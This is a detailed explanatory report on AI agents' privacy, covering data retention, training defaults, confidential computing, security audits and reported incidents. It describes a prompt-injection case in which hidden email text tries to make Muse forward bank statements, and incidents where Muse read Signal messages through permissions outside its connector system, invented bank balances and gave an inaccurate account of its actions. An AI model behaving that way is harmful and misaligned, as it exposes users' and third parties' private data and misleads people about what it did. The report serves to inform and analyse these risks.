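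| dots | On by default for personal ChatGPT plans, under a general setting | Authorized OpenAI personnel, for ChatGPT in general | Information received from ChatGPT stays after the user stops the sharing; users can request deletion | October and November 2026 |
| Gemini | On by default | Possible by default | Saved in an activity history by default; kept for 72 hours if the user turns the history off | EFF's review, before September 2026 |
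| Siri AI | No personal data stored on Apple's servers, according to Apple | No access for Apple, according to Apple | Not stored on the servers, according to Apple | 2026 |

Apple's position is the most restrictive, but it depends on the technical design of its servers. It is also a change from the older Siri. EFF found that when someone dictated a WhatsApp message, that version sent Apple the text and the recipient's phone number. Apple said it kept no transcript unless the user had opted in to a program for improving Siri.

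### Training and human review

The journalist Fried (2026) confirmed on September 25, in *Meta's new motto*, that Meta trains on Muse interactions unless users opt out. Meta's launch announcement of September 8 doesn't define "interactions". Priya's instructions to Muse clearly count, but it's unclear whether Sam's messages, which Muse read while following those instructions, do too.

OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is similarly on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT* page as of November 2026. The page doesn't mention dots, but dots belong to a ChatGPT account, so the setting probably applies to them. Some connected sources, including Google's services, have extra rules that can keep their data out of training.

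Turning the setting off doesn't cover voice mode or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which each have a separate control. If a user rates a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out. A user might well press thumbs down because an agent booked a steakhouse for a vegetarian. If that rule applies to dots, OpenAI could then train on the whole exchange, including any of Sam's words quoted in it.

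People may also read the data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* describes one example. OpenAI says it limits access to authorized personnel who need it and logs each access. It also advises users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". That advice made sense for a chatbot, since the user typed everything the chatbot received. An agent fetches information itself, so Priya can't hold back a message she has forgotten about.

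By default, Google can have people review Gemini interactions and can use them for training, according to EFF. If the user turns off activity history, Google says it doesn't review the conversations or use them to improve its models, but it still keeps them for 72 hours. EFF noted that no technical barrier stops Google from reading them during that time.

### Deleting the dinner

If Priya later regrets giving the agent so much access, disconnecting her messages won't remove what it has already read. With ChatGPT, she has to delete existing chats, saved files, the memory summary and other memories separately. If she deletes the memories but leaves the app connected, ChatGPT can get the same information from her messages again.

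Deletion also takes time. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons, according to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), a guide based on OpenAI's pages as of December 6. The memory summary built from a chat can remain for 30 more days, Rojas reported in November in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (2026).

OpenAI has kept screenshots longer for a separate browsing agent. *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for that product, says that the company keeps screenshots and browsing history until the user deletes the chat, and then removes them within 90 days. The same limit may not apply to dots, but the page shows that an operator can keep pictures of an agent's work indefinitely if the user doesn't delete the chat.

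Dots can share memory with ChatGPT. Grantham-Philips reported on October 19 that users can turn this sharing off, but that a dot keeps what it has already received. Users can ask OpenAI to delete or correct personal information, though their rights depend on where they live.

The security company Kaspersky points out in *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* that once a developer has trained a model on someone's content, that content can't be removed from the model. Opting out therefore protects users most if they do it before connecting anything. A default that permits training applies during the first days, when a new user may connect years of mail before exploring the settings.

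Users also need to know what there is to delete. Google's activity history for Gemini should help, but EFF found entries as vague as "Prompted a Communications query". Priya couldn't tell from that entry whether Gemini had sent one text message or read a month of them.

### Legal demands

Any data that an operator keeps and can read may become evidence. Meta's general privacy policy allows Meta to share information from AI interactions with others, including law enforcement, and OpenAI may keep data past its 30-day deletion period for legal reasons, among others. Meta's promises about advertising don't limit what it has to give a court.

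If Priya hadn't used an agent, an investigator trying to reconstruct her evening might have had to approach her calendar provider, a messaging company, the booking site and her bank. The agent's history could contain all of that information, with a summary, so a single demand to the operator could produce it. A short retention period reduces this risk, as does a system that the operator can't read, such as the confidential version of Muse that Meta has promised.

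### Which terms govern Muse?

In December 2025 Meta extended its privacy policy to "AI at Meta", its collective name for its AI products. The change allows Meta to collect prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, and to use them to personalize ads, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Meta may also record what other people tell its AI about a user.

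Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reported Meta's own example, in which someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Thirty-six privacy, consumer and civil rights groups had already asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, objecting that Meta offered no basic opt-out. Tech Brew also found that US users have no full opt-out.

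At Muse's launch nine months later, Meta said Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data in a user's virtual machine, with its ad systems. If Priya asks Meta AI inside Instagram for a vegetarian restaurant, Meta may use her question to choose ads, but it promises not to pass the same question to its ad systems if she asks Muse. Fried confirmed that some of Muse's privacy protections don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app.

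The two statements are compatible if the policy gives Meta broad permission and the promise is Meta's own limit on that permission for one product. The policy's definition of "AI at Meta" looks broad enough to include Muse, and the policy already had a clause on agents before Muse launched. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, dates the clause to July 24, 2026, and notes that the policy gives no retention period for AI interactions.

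Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention the general policy or explain which prevails if the two conflict. Most plausibly, the promise controls advertising, and the general policy covers what the promise leaves out, such as legal demands. To learn the rules for Muse, users therefore have to combine a press announcement, a policy for all of Meta's products and the app's settings.

### When Muse acts inside Instagram

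The promise is less clear when Muse uses Meta's other products through its Instagram and Facebook connectors. Suppose Muse searches Instagram for restaurants for Priya and saves two posts. Her conversation with Muse stays out of the ad systems, but Instagram may have its own record of the search and the saved posts. As worded, the promise covers conversations and data in the virtual machine, not data that Instagram creates when Muse uses it.

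Meta's general policy allows it to personalize ads using activity on its products. Unless Meta separates Muse's actions from Priya's, Instagram could treat the search as her own and show her restaurant ads. Meta's launch announcement doesn't address whether it excludes Muse's actions from ad targeting. A smaller issue is that the announcement doesn't make clear whether the promise still applies to telemetry once it leaves the virtual machine, as it is designed to do.

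Meta can also learn about the dinner from the restaurant. Many businesses that advertise on Facebook and Instagram send Meta reports of their customers' purchases, and the restaurant could report a booking that Muse made. Naidu noted that the December policy expanded Meta's collection of data about people's use of other companies' products and services, online and in person. So Priya might see an ad for a similar restaurant even if Meta fully kept its promise.

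OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. A company could keep that promise and still use conversations to choose which ads to show, and OpenAI's data controls page refers to separate settings for how it personalizes ads. Meta's promise for Muse covers Meta's own ad systems, so on paper it protects users more in this respect.

### What the companies stand to gain

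Meta makes most of its money by using what it knows about people to target ads, so critics often doubt that it would build an agent with access to email and messages and then leave the data alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* on October 2, 2026, that many people suspect Muse of being another ploy to gather as much personal data as possible. Google has a similar incentive because it also earns its money mainly from advertising. Apple earns most of its revenue from devices and has less to gain from reading their contents.

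Meta has expressly ruled out using Muse data for advertising, but the data may be more valuable for training models. The public internet contains plenty of text about restaurants but few complete records of someone choosing a date, negotiating with a friend and correcting a booking that went wrong. Such records show which actions succeeded. Muse's default setting already permits their use for training, which is more direct evidence of Meta's interest than its business model.

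Meta also plans to earn commissions. Fried quoted Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, as saying that Meta would offer a lot of free use and expected that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions". The fees would give Meta income that doesn't depend on targeted ads, and it could collect them without reading anything about Sam's divorce. But they would also give Meta a reason to keep records of purchases, and perhaps to have Muse favor restaurants that pay the fee. EPIC warned that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. A fee on each booking would make that misunderstanding more harmful.

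An agent's memory has commercial value even if the operator never trains on it or uses it for ads. After a year, Priya's agent has stored her friends' diets and which evenings she keeps free, and a rival would start without that information. This discourages her from leaving and gives the operator a reason to store as much as possible. OpenAI lets people on personal plans export their data, which makes switching easier. But if Priya gives the exported file to another agent, a second company has the same information about Sam.

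A paid subscription doesn't necessarily change how an operator treats a user's data. OpenAI turns training on by default for Plus and Pro subscribers, as it does for free users. It turns training off by default for businesses and schools, which are more likely to have lawyers who read the contract. The main argument that operators won't misuse data is that they can earn enough from subscriptions and would lose customers if they did. OpenAI sells several plans, and Muse has paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month, but Meta expects most use of Muse to be free.

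Reputation may be a stronger restraint. Fried argued that a personal agent is nearly useless unless people trust it with their email, finances and health data, and that the company that wins this market will have to earn that trust. If so, secretly using Muse conversations for ads could cost Meta far more than the ads would bring in. Meta's plan for a version it can't read supports this argument, since a company that only wanted to collect data would have little reason to build one.

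But reputation deters only conduct that outsiders are likely to discover. People would notice if Muse published their messages, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a conversation had slightly changed which ads they saw, or that contractors had read it. Fried also thought Meta's history had left a trust gap that the company could close only with a new track record.

None of these motives is evidence that Meta has used a Muse conversation to choose an ad. Meta's internal records could show whether it has. Outsiders could also test this by telling Muse different things from matched accounts and comparing the ads each account receives. They would have to keep Muse out of Meta's other apps and away from businesses that report their sales to Meta, because a search Muse makes on Instagram or a restaurant's own report could produce the same ads without any conversation reaching the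 ad systems.

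## Can technical design keep the operator from reading the data?

Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations away from its ad systems holds only as long as Meta's staff and software follow it. A company that has only promised not to look at data can still open it for a court, and a dishonest employee can ignore the promise. A company can instead try to build a system whose data it can't decrypt, even if it later wants to. If it succeeds, neither a court nor an employee can get readable data from the company.

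### Four places to run an agent

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is being sent or stored, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to use it. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes them as expensive and esoteric, and they are far too slow for everyday use of a large language model. The model therefore has to process the user's messages unencrypted on some machine, and privacy from the operator depends on who controls that machine.

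| Design | Where the model reads the data | What stops the operator from looking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the phone | In the phone's memory | The data stays on the phone unless software sends it | Simpler Siri AI requests |
| Ordinary cloud service | On the operator's shared servers | Company policy and internal access controls | Many Gemini features |
| Isolated cloud virtual machine | On the operator's servers, though the user's files have a machine of their own | Company policy and internal access controls | Muse |
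| Confidential computing | In protected memory on a server | The processor encrypts the memory, and the user's device checks the server's software first | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |

### Processing on the phone

Privacy advocates generally prefer to keep the model on the phone. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for EFF). dkg calls local processing the "baseline step for privacy preservation" (*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post accompanying an article for the American Civil Liberties Union).

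Processing on the phone is also easier to check. The researchers in Edinburgh and Dublin could study what data idle phones sent because they had the phones. Outsiders don't have that kind of access to a server in Meta's data center.

The main obstacle to running an agent entirely on the phone is memory. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, all have to be available while it runs. At half a byte each, 3 billion parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes, which a modern phone can hold. A trillion would take up 500 gigabytes, about forty times the memory of a 12-gigabyte phone. Small models can summarize a notification or find a photo, but they are more likely than large ones to lose track during a task with 24 steps.

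Local processing also doesn't stop the software around the model from sending data elsewhere, for example in an error report or an online backup.

9to5Mac reported that Apple planned for Siri AI to use the most private option that could handle each request and move to a server only when necessary. But in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager said that Apple has no setting that lets organizations allow only the features that run on the device, though they can turn off individual features.

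### What Muse Secure VM isolates

Meta calls each Muse user's virtual machine a Muse Secure VM. An outer wall separates it from other users' machines and from Meta's internal systems, and an inner wall separates the agent from the programs that supervise it.

Muse works inside a container, a closed-off part of the machine with its own files and network connection. It can install programs there and run code it has written. Sheasha explains that even a full administrator inside the container has only the rights of an unprivileged user outside it. The credentials and security programs are outside the container.

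Meta designed the machine assuming that an attacker might take control of the agent. The most likely method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose Priya receives an email with invisible text telling Muse to forward her bank statements to a stranger. If Muse tries to send them, its traffic has to pass through the Sentinel, which runs outside the container and which Muse can't override. The Sentinel checks the request against existing permissions. If none covers it, Priya gets a message asking her to approve or refuse the request. That message doesn't pass through the model, so a hijacked agent can't reword it.

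The same wall keeps Priya's passwords from the model, which handles only stand-ins that Mathrubhumi (2026) calls surrogate tokens. The weak point is an overly broad permission. If Priya had already allowed Muse to send any email without asking, the Sentinel might allow it to forward her bank statements because her own rule permitted it.

Additional safety models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and dangerous uses of the model. This protects users, but it also means Meta's software automatically examines the exchanges as a normal part of the service.

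Muse's virtual machine isolation has also had flaws. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive Meta databases.

Neither wall is meant to keep Meta from reading the data. Meta runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, and on ordinary hardware a hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts. Muse's model also runs on Meta's servers outside the user's virtual machine, so the text it processes has to be sent to those servers anyway.

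David Singleton, the Meta vice president responsible for engineering its consumer AI products, acknowledged to Wired that Meta could technically look inside users' machines, though its policies bar it from doing so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta had no reason to exaggerate its access at a product launch, so there is little reason to doubt the statement. The standard version of Muse protects users from thieves, from one another and from a deceived agent, but they rely on Meta's policy for protection from Meta itself.

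### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing limits what the owner of a server can see. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that it encrypts with a key the rest of the server can't obtain. Software inside the environment works with readable data, but a hypervisor or administrator outside it can access only encrypted data. Meta's technical paper on Private Processing, the company's system for AI features in WhatsApp, lists system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the hardware among those the environment should keep out.

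The user still needs to know that the server really works this way, since a dishonest company could run an ordinary server and describe it as a protected one. Remote attestation deals with this before the phone sends anything:

1. As the server starts, its processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software being loaded. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
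2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of software the company has approved, ideally in a public log that the company can add to but not rewrite.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only the protected environment can decrypt it. If not, it sends nothing.

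MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that the evidence of what is running comes from the chip rather than from whoever operates it. The user doesn't have to take the operator's word for it, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation confirms which program a server is running, but it doesn't show that the program is harmless. If a company released software that secretly sent its staff a copy of every message, a server running that software would pass the check. Someone outside the company therefore needs to be able to examine the released software, and to actually do so.

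### Siri AI and Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. "Stateless computation" means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward. "Enforceable guarantees" must rest on the technology itself rather than on policy. "No privileged runtime access" means that staff get no special access, even during an emergency. "Non-targetability" means that an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" means that outsiders can check that Apple's servers run the software it publishes.

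Apple still needs some information to keep the servers working. Logs that recorded the text of requests could easily undo the other protections. Only fields that Apple approved in advance may leave a server, according to *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an analysis by the security company Sentry.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centers. Apple sends the most demanding work there, including complex reasoning and what it calls "agentic tool-use", so requests that have Siri AI act as a phone agent are among the most likely to run on a Google server.

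This doesn't by itself let Google read them. Apple's devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data if tampered with, Apple requires evidence rooted in at least two independent vendors, so one compromised supplier can't vouch for a server on its own. Apple's contract also forbids Google from training on customers' requests, 9to5Mac noted. The full protections weren't in place from the start. Apple said it would phase them in during the summer preview, before releasing iOS 27 to the public.

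Users can find out afterward which requests left their device. According to Apple's instructions, they can turn on a log called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, choose how long it should cover, and export it as a file. The log also lists requests sent to outside services through what Apple calls extensions. Few people are likely to use the log, and it doesn't help anyone who wants to know where a request will go before making it.

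### Gemini and Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips, and phones connect to it through attestation and encryption, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. A large model can use many chips in several servers, so the servers also have to check one another. According to Google's technical brief, they do this through attestation and encrypt the data they exchange, and administrators can't access the running software.

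Google also tries to conceal who sent a request. According to The Hacker News (2025), relays run by other companies hide the internet address the request came from, and anonymous tokens let the system confirm that a user is entitled to the service without attaching an identity to the request.

These protections cover only part of what Gemini does. According to TechInformed, the first features to use them were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries in the Recorder app. Google says it may use Private AI Compute, among other technologies, for data that such proactive features gather in the background. It also says that many Gemini Intelligence features use the same infrastructure as its other products, which means they run on an ordinary cloud service.

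Google hasn't clearly stated which group app automation belongs to. EFF found that nothing technical stops Google from reading Gemini conversations, which suggests that most chats, at least, are outside the protected system. A suggestion Priya never asked for could therefore have stronger protection than the dinner she asked Gemini to arrange. The activity list Google plans for Android wouldn't show her which system handled her data, since Google says the list will show the assistants and apps involved but doesn't mention the servers they used.

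### Why an always-on agent is harder to protect

Private Cloud Compute can delete a request as soon as it has answered it. If someone discovers a flaw in a server next month, today's requests will already be gone. But an agent like Muse has to store details of Sam's diet, the credentials for Priya's email and the results of half-finished work, so an attacker who gets in after a year could find the whole year's data.

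Meta's answer is Muse Confidential VM, which is supposed to run each user's machine in a trusted execution environment and encrypt everything in it with a key that only the user holds. Meta is developing it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal. It plans to publish the compiled software and a public log of versions, and to let selected security firms inspect the source code. In September, Meta promised to release it "later this year". It does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026, so people still use the standard machine that Singleton described.

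Keeping the only permanent copy of the key on the user's phone can interrupt the agent's work. Suppose Priya asks Muse to watch for a cheap flight overnight, and her phone's battery dies. The machine can keep working while the key is in its protected memory. But a restart erases that memory, and the machine then can't open its disk until Priya charges her phone. System updates can cause such interruptions. XenoSpectrum cited one user who saw an update replace the whole machine.

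Meta could avoid the interruption with a service that gives the key to any new machine that passes attestation. The agent would then recover without the phone, but whoever decides which software passes would in effect control the key. Backups have the same problem. If Priya loses her phone, she loses a year of her agent's memory unless Meta can restore her data without her help, and if Meta can do that, it has a way to reach the data.

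The model needs protection too, because Muse's model and browser run outside the user's machine. Encrypting that machine alone would leave the text readable wherever the model processes it. Meta already runs AI models in protected hardware through Private Processing, and *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a private chat feature that Meta built on it. That feature handled only text, but an agent also has to process web pages, files and screenshots, and sign in to other services.

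Operators also want to detect people who use agents for fraud or hacking, which is difficult if they can't see what the agents do. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by an OpenAI engineer, Tetali, argues that safety and privacy are compatible and that confidential computing can support strong safeguards. Meta could, for example, run its classifiers inside the protected machine. But if a classifier sent suspicious conversations to Meta's staff, users would again depend on Meta's rules for what counts as suspicious.

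### Signal's objection

Signal doesn't accept confidential computing as an answer to its concerns about agents. Whittaker called it an incomplete solution and objected that such systems "still leave the power to determine the extent of privacy guarantees" with the companies that provide them.

This is correct about who makes the decisions. Google chose to give Magic Cue a protected server without promising the same for all of Gemini, and Apple chose to move its most demanding requests into another company's data centers. The people whose messages are involved had no say. If Ben asks an assistant about Ana's message, his phone may verify the server, but neither Ana nor Signal can set conditions or check what happened.

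The objection is weaker as a claim that these systems are no better than a promise. A company that relies on policy can change its conduct without anyone outside noticing. If Apple wanted to weaken Private Cloud Compute, it would have to publish the new server software, because its devices are designed to refuse servers running unpublished software. Apple could still lower its guarantees, but doing so in secret would be much harder.

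Signal could also weaken its own app with an update, and its users rely on outsiders to notice. But Signal publishes its source code, which people can read. Apple has committed to publishing binaries, the compiled form that computers run, which take experts much longer to understand than source code.

### What outside reviewers found

Security firms have examined several of these systems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues found in a pre-launch audit of Private Processing. Eight were severe enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy guarantees.

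In one case, the system loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken the system's fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used those files to make the server load extra code that recorded every message. The fingerprint would still have matched, so users' phones would not have reported a problem.

Another flaw was that the server's proof of its identity was not tied to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its proof and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere and reused the proof indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from each new connection in the proof.

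The system also relied on the processor's built-in software to report its own security updates correctly. An outdated version with known vulnerabilities could have falsely reported that it was up to date. The phone now checks the report against a certificate signed by the chip's manufacturer.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which the auditors rated as minor. Trail of Bits concluded that protected hardware can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right, and expected other companies to repeat the same mistakes.

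Google hired another security firm, NCC Group, to review Private AI Compute in 2025. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall design, followed by a closer review of selected components. The Hacker News reported that the reviewers found three problems in the attestation system. NCC Group also acknowledged that it could only partially cover some components, including the address-hiding relay and the public log. An outside researcher used Apple's public testing tools to find a serious flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute and received $150,000.

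These reviews found flaws the companies had missed, which is good evidence that outside inspection works but weaker evidence that the systems are now secure. The audits covered particular versions, and the WhatsApp findings show that a phone's automatic check can succeed on a compromised server. An audit of Private Processing is also little evidence of how secure Muse is, because Muse stores far more data and connects to many more services.

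### What a sealed server still reveals

Even a server that works perfectly leaves its operator with metadata, such as when a request arrived and how large it was. NCC Group found that timing differences in Google's relay could identify a user under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once that it is hard to match a request to a person. An always-on agent doesn't get the same protection from other users' traffic. Each Muse machine belongs to one account, so Meta would know whose machine was busy at 3 a.m. even if it couldn't see what the machine was doing.

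Software updates are another weak point, because every new version could introduce a flaw or a deliberate leak. To rule this out, researchers need to build the published source code themselves and get exactly the program that the servers run. Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress toward this with Private Processing but that complete reproducibility remained difficult. Researchers would also have to repeat the check after every update.

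Physical attacks can defeat the hardware protections. Trail of Bits noted that the AMD technology behind Private Processing doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, even though Meta's paper lists people with physical access among those the system should keep out. Researchers have published such attacks on both AMD's and Intel's versions. A thief would have to break into a guarded data center to use one, but the operator already owns the building and the machines. This is why dkg said the promises of confidential computing rest on "shaky foundations" when the adversary is as powerful as Meta. Apple's design takes some account of the problem by requiring that outsiders be able to check everything from the firmware up, rather than relying on protected memory alone.

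No server design can protect what an agent sends elsewhere. Even if nobody could read the data on the server running Muse, the restaurant would still learn about Priya's allergy, and Instagram would still receive any search Muse made there.

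## What do the reported incidents show?

An agent that mentions something private the user never told it may have read it through a permission the user had forgotten, received it from someone else's account by mistake, or made it up. Only the first would mean that the operator had collected that user's data. A mix-up between accounts would be a security failure involving data the operator already held, and an invented detail might involve no personal data.

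The evidence in the cases reported so far ranges from recorded network traffic to one person's memory of what he tapped during setup.

### Bank balances from the Doubao phone

ByteDance's Doubao agent could see and operate every app on the Nubia M153 because it was part of the phone's operating system. In a video that spread widely in China, one owner found that their bank balance was also visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Sacks describes other owners who tried the same thing and posted that they had found card balances, unpaid bills, digital yuan wallets and wealth management accounts.

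The agent could read a balance from the bank app's screen, just as the owner would. The other devices were linked to the phone through the owner's Doubao account, so the balance must have left the phone, most likely through ByteDance's servers. People in China asked whether ByteDance was training its AI on such data. The videos don't show whether it was, because ordinary syncing of a user's history between devices would look the same. They also don't show whether ByteDance kept the balances or whether its staff could read them.

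The owners had approved the agent by buying the phone, and they may also have asked it to open their bank's app. Most people would not expect either action to make their balance appear on a tablet.

Within days, many of China's largest apps blocked the phone, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and payment service Alipay, and Tencent's messaging and payments app WeChat. WeChat said the phone had triggered its controls for high-risk activity. Banks couldn't distinguish the agent's taps from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect.

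These blocks are weak evidence that ByteDance misused anyone's data. Fraud by outsiders is a separate danger from misuse by ByteDance, and Alibaba and Tencent also had a commercial reason to block the phone's agent. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake", and both companies stood to lose traffic and data to a rival whose agent could use their apps on people's behalf.

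ByteDance then switched off the agent's control of WeChat and restricted its use in banking and payment apps. These limits reduced what the agent could access, but ByteDance set them itself and could lift them later.

### A columnist's messages on a Mac

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes his account. Aten was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to gather research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

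Aten hadn't asked for any of this, and he remembered "explicitly choosing not to let it have access". If his account is accurate, Muse probably didn't make the messages up. A model might guess that a technology columnist was discussing iPhones in September, but it would be much less likely to guess both the conversation and the editor's request at the right moment. The deadline could have come from another source Aten had connected, such as email, but that wouldn't easily explain the details about the conversation.

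Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the Messages integration is "entirely opt-in". According to Grantham-Philips, Stone said a user has to turn on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had turned on neither.

In Reece's experiment, macOS blocked an app without Full Disk Access from reading the Messages database, which supports part of Meta's reply. The comparison is reasonable because the app, like Muse, runs outside the Mac's sandbox. Reece thought Aten would have noticed the prompt that appears if an app tries to go through another program, and was "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the database without permission.

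But Reece tested his own computer, and he couldn't establish which settings were on when Aten received the notification. He acknowledged that this is hard to work out afterward. Aten might have granted Full Disk Access during setup and forgotten. Muse might also have read the messages without opening the database, a possibility Reece's experiment didn't cover.

When Aten asked Muse what had happened, it replied that it had been reading his notifications. Reece considered this a clear hallucination, meaning the model had made it up. TechRadar called it a lie, but nobody has shown an intent to deceive. A language model has no reliable record of why it acted. Unless the software gives it a log of the tools it used, it generates a plausible answer from the text it has, and that answer can be wrong without any attempt to hide something. Muse's explanation is therefore poor evidence for either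 side.

### The Signal reminder

Two months later, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, by Reuters reporter Paul (2026), described more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted behavior by Muse. Many of the posts were in a group where employees report problems to the team building the agent.

One employee wrote that Muse, on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and said she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had also received unprompted messages about apps he hadn't connected. He had then found that his Android phone let Muse read notifications, which he said was the default.

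Reuters described the post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. It retrieved the text through its notification permission on an Android phone and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. In both tests, it bypassed Meta's own connector system and relied on permissions granted during setup. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the same requests failed on an iPhone. That fits Apple's general rule that iPhone apps can't read one another's data.

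Signal has an interest in the result because it competes with WhatsApp and campaigns against this kind of access. But anyone with Muse and a Signal account could repeat the test, and Meta, in its reply, discussed whether users had given permission but did not deny that the access was possible. The testers told Muse to read the messages, so the test shows only what it could do when asked. The evidence that it also reads messages unprompted comes from the employee's account of the reminder.

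Muse's model runs in Meta's data center, so the notification's text almost certainly reached Meta's servers before Muse could write a reminder about it. The sister had chosen an encrypted service and had no say in this. Nobody has established how long Meta kept the text or whether it could end up in training data.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples "isolated incidents" and told Paul that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a Meta spokesperson said that notification access is an Android option available to apps in general, and that users have to opt in. On a Mac, the spokesperson said, users first have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. The spokesperson added that employees have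 versions of Muse with some functions that the public versions lack.

The colleague described notification access as a default, which appears to contradict Meta's statement that people opt in. Android normally makes the user grant this permission by hand, so an ordinary app can't start with it switched on. Muse may request the permission during setup and then use it for any app by default. Someone could tap through that request on the first day and truthfully say weeks later that they never connected Signal. The contradiction could also arise because the employee and public versions differ, though the Android test suggests that the access wasn't limited to one employee's phone.

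The Mac test also shows how Aten and Meta could both be right. Aten said he never gave Muse access to Messages, and Meta replied that Muse can't open the Messages database without two approvals, Full Disk Access and the Messages connector. The testers got messages from the screen instead, using accessibility and screen recording. A user who refused both database approvals but allowed accessibility and screen recording so that Muse could operate the computer could still have their messages read.

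This would make Muse's explanation partly plausible, because a screenshot can include a notification in the corner of the screen. But it is only a possibility, because the Reuters test took place after Aten's report and involved Signal rather than Apple's Messages, and Aten may not have granted the screen permissions either.

In the week of Paul's report, Apple changed macOS to give people more control over how agents use their data, following its announcement in October.

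### Bank balances nobody recognized

Another Meta employee used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing. In early November, Muse included a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57 in one of its weather and tide messages. He wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared that the balances belonged to someone else.

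Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and products they hadn't ordered. One said Muse had offered to contact a seller about a coffee table, but that this was "not my conversation". An employee suggested there might be a "cross-account context leak", in which information from one user's conversations enters another's.

Paul couldn't establish whether Muse had revealed other people's information or invented it. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team, which develops its AI, told the feedback group that Muse had probably invented it. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage people between conversations. If there is nothing useful to report when a prompt arrives, the model may make up a plausible update. The team member said these inventions tended to involve "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.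 Some people had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

This explanation fits how language models work. A model can generate an exact balance like $2,722.58 as easily as a round number, so the precision doesn't show that the figure was copied from a record. The explanation would also account for why so many messages were about subjects the employees had never discussed with Muse.

But it doesn't rule out that some cases were real mix-ups. Roberts told Paul that "many" of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them, which doesn't explain the others. Ma's article describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but it cites only the explanation from inside Meta. Meta could check whether any Muse user had those two balances at the time. If one did, coincidence would be very unlikely.

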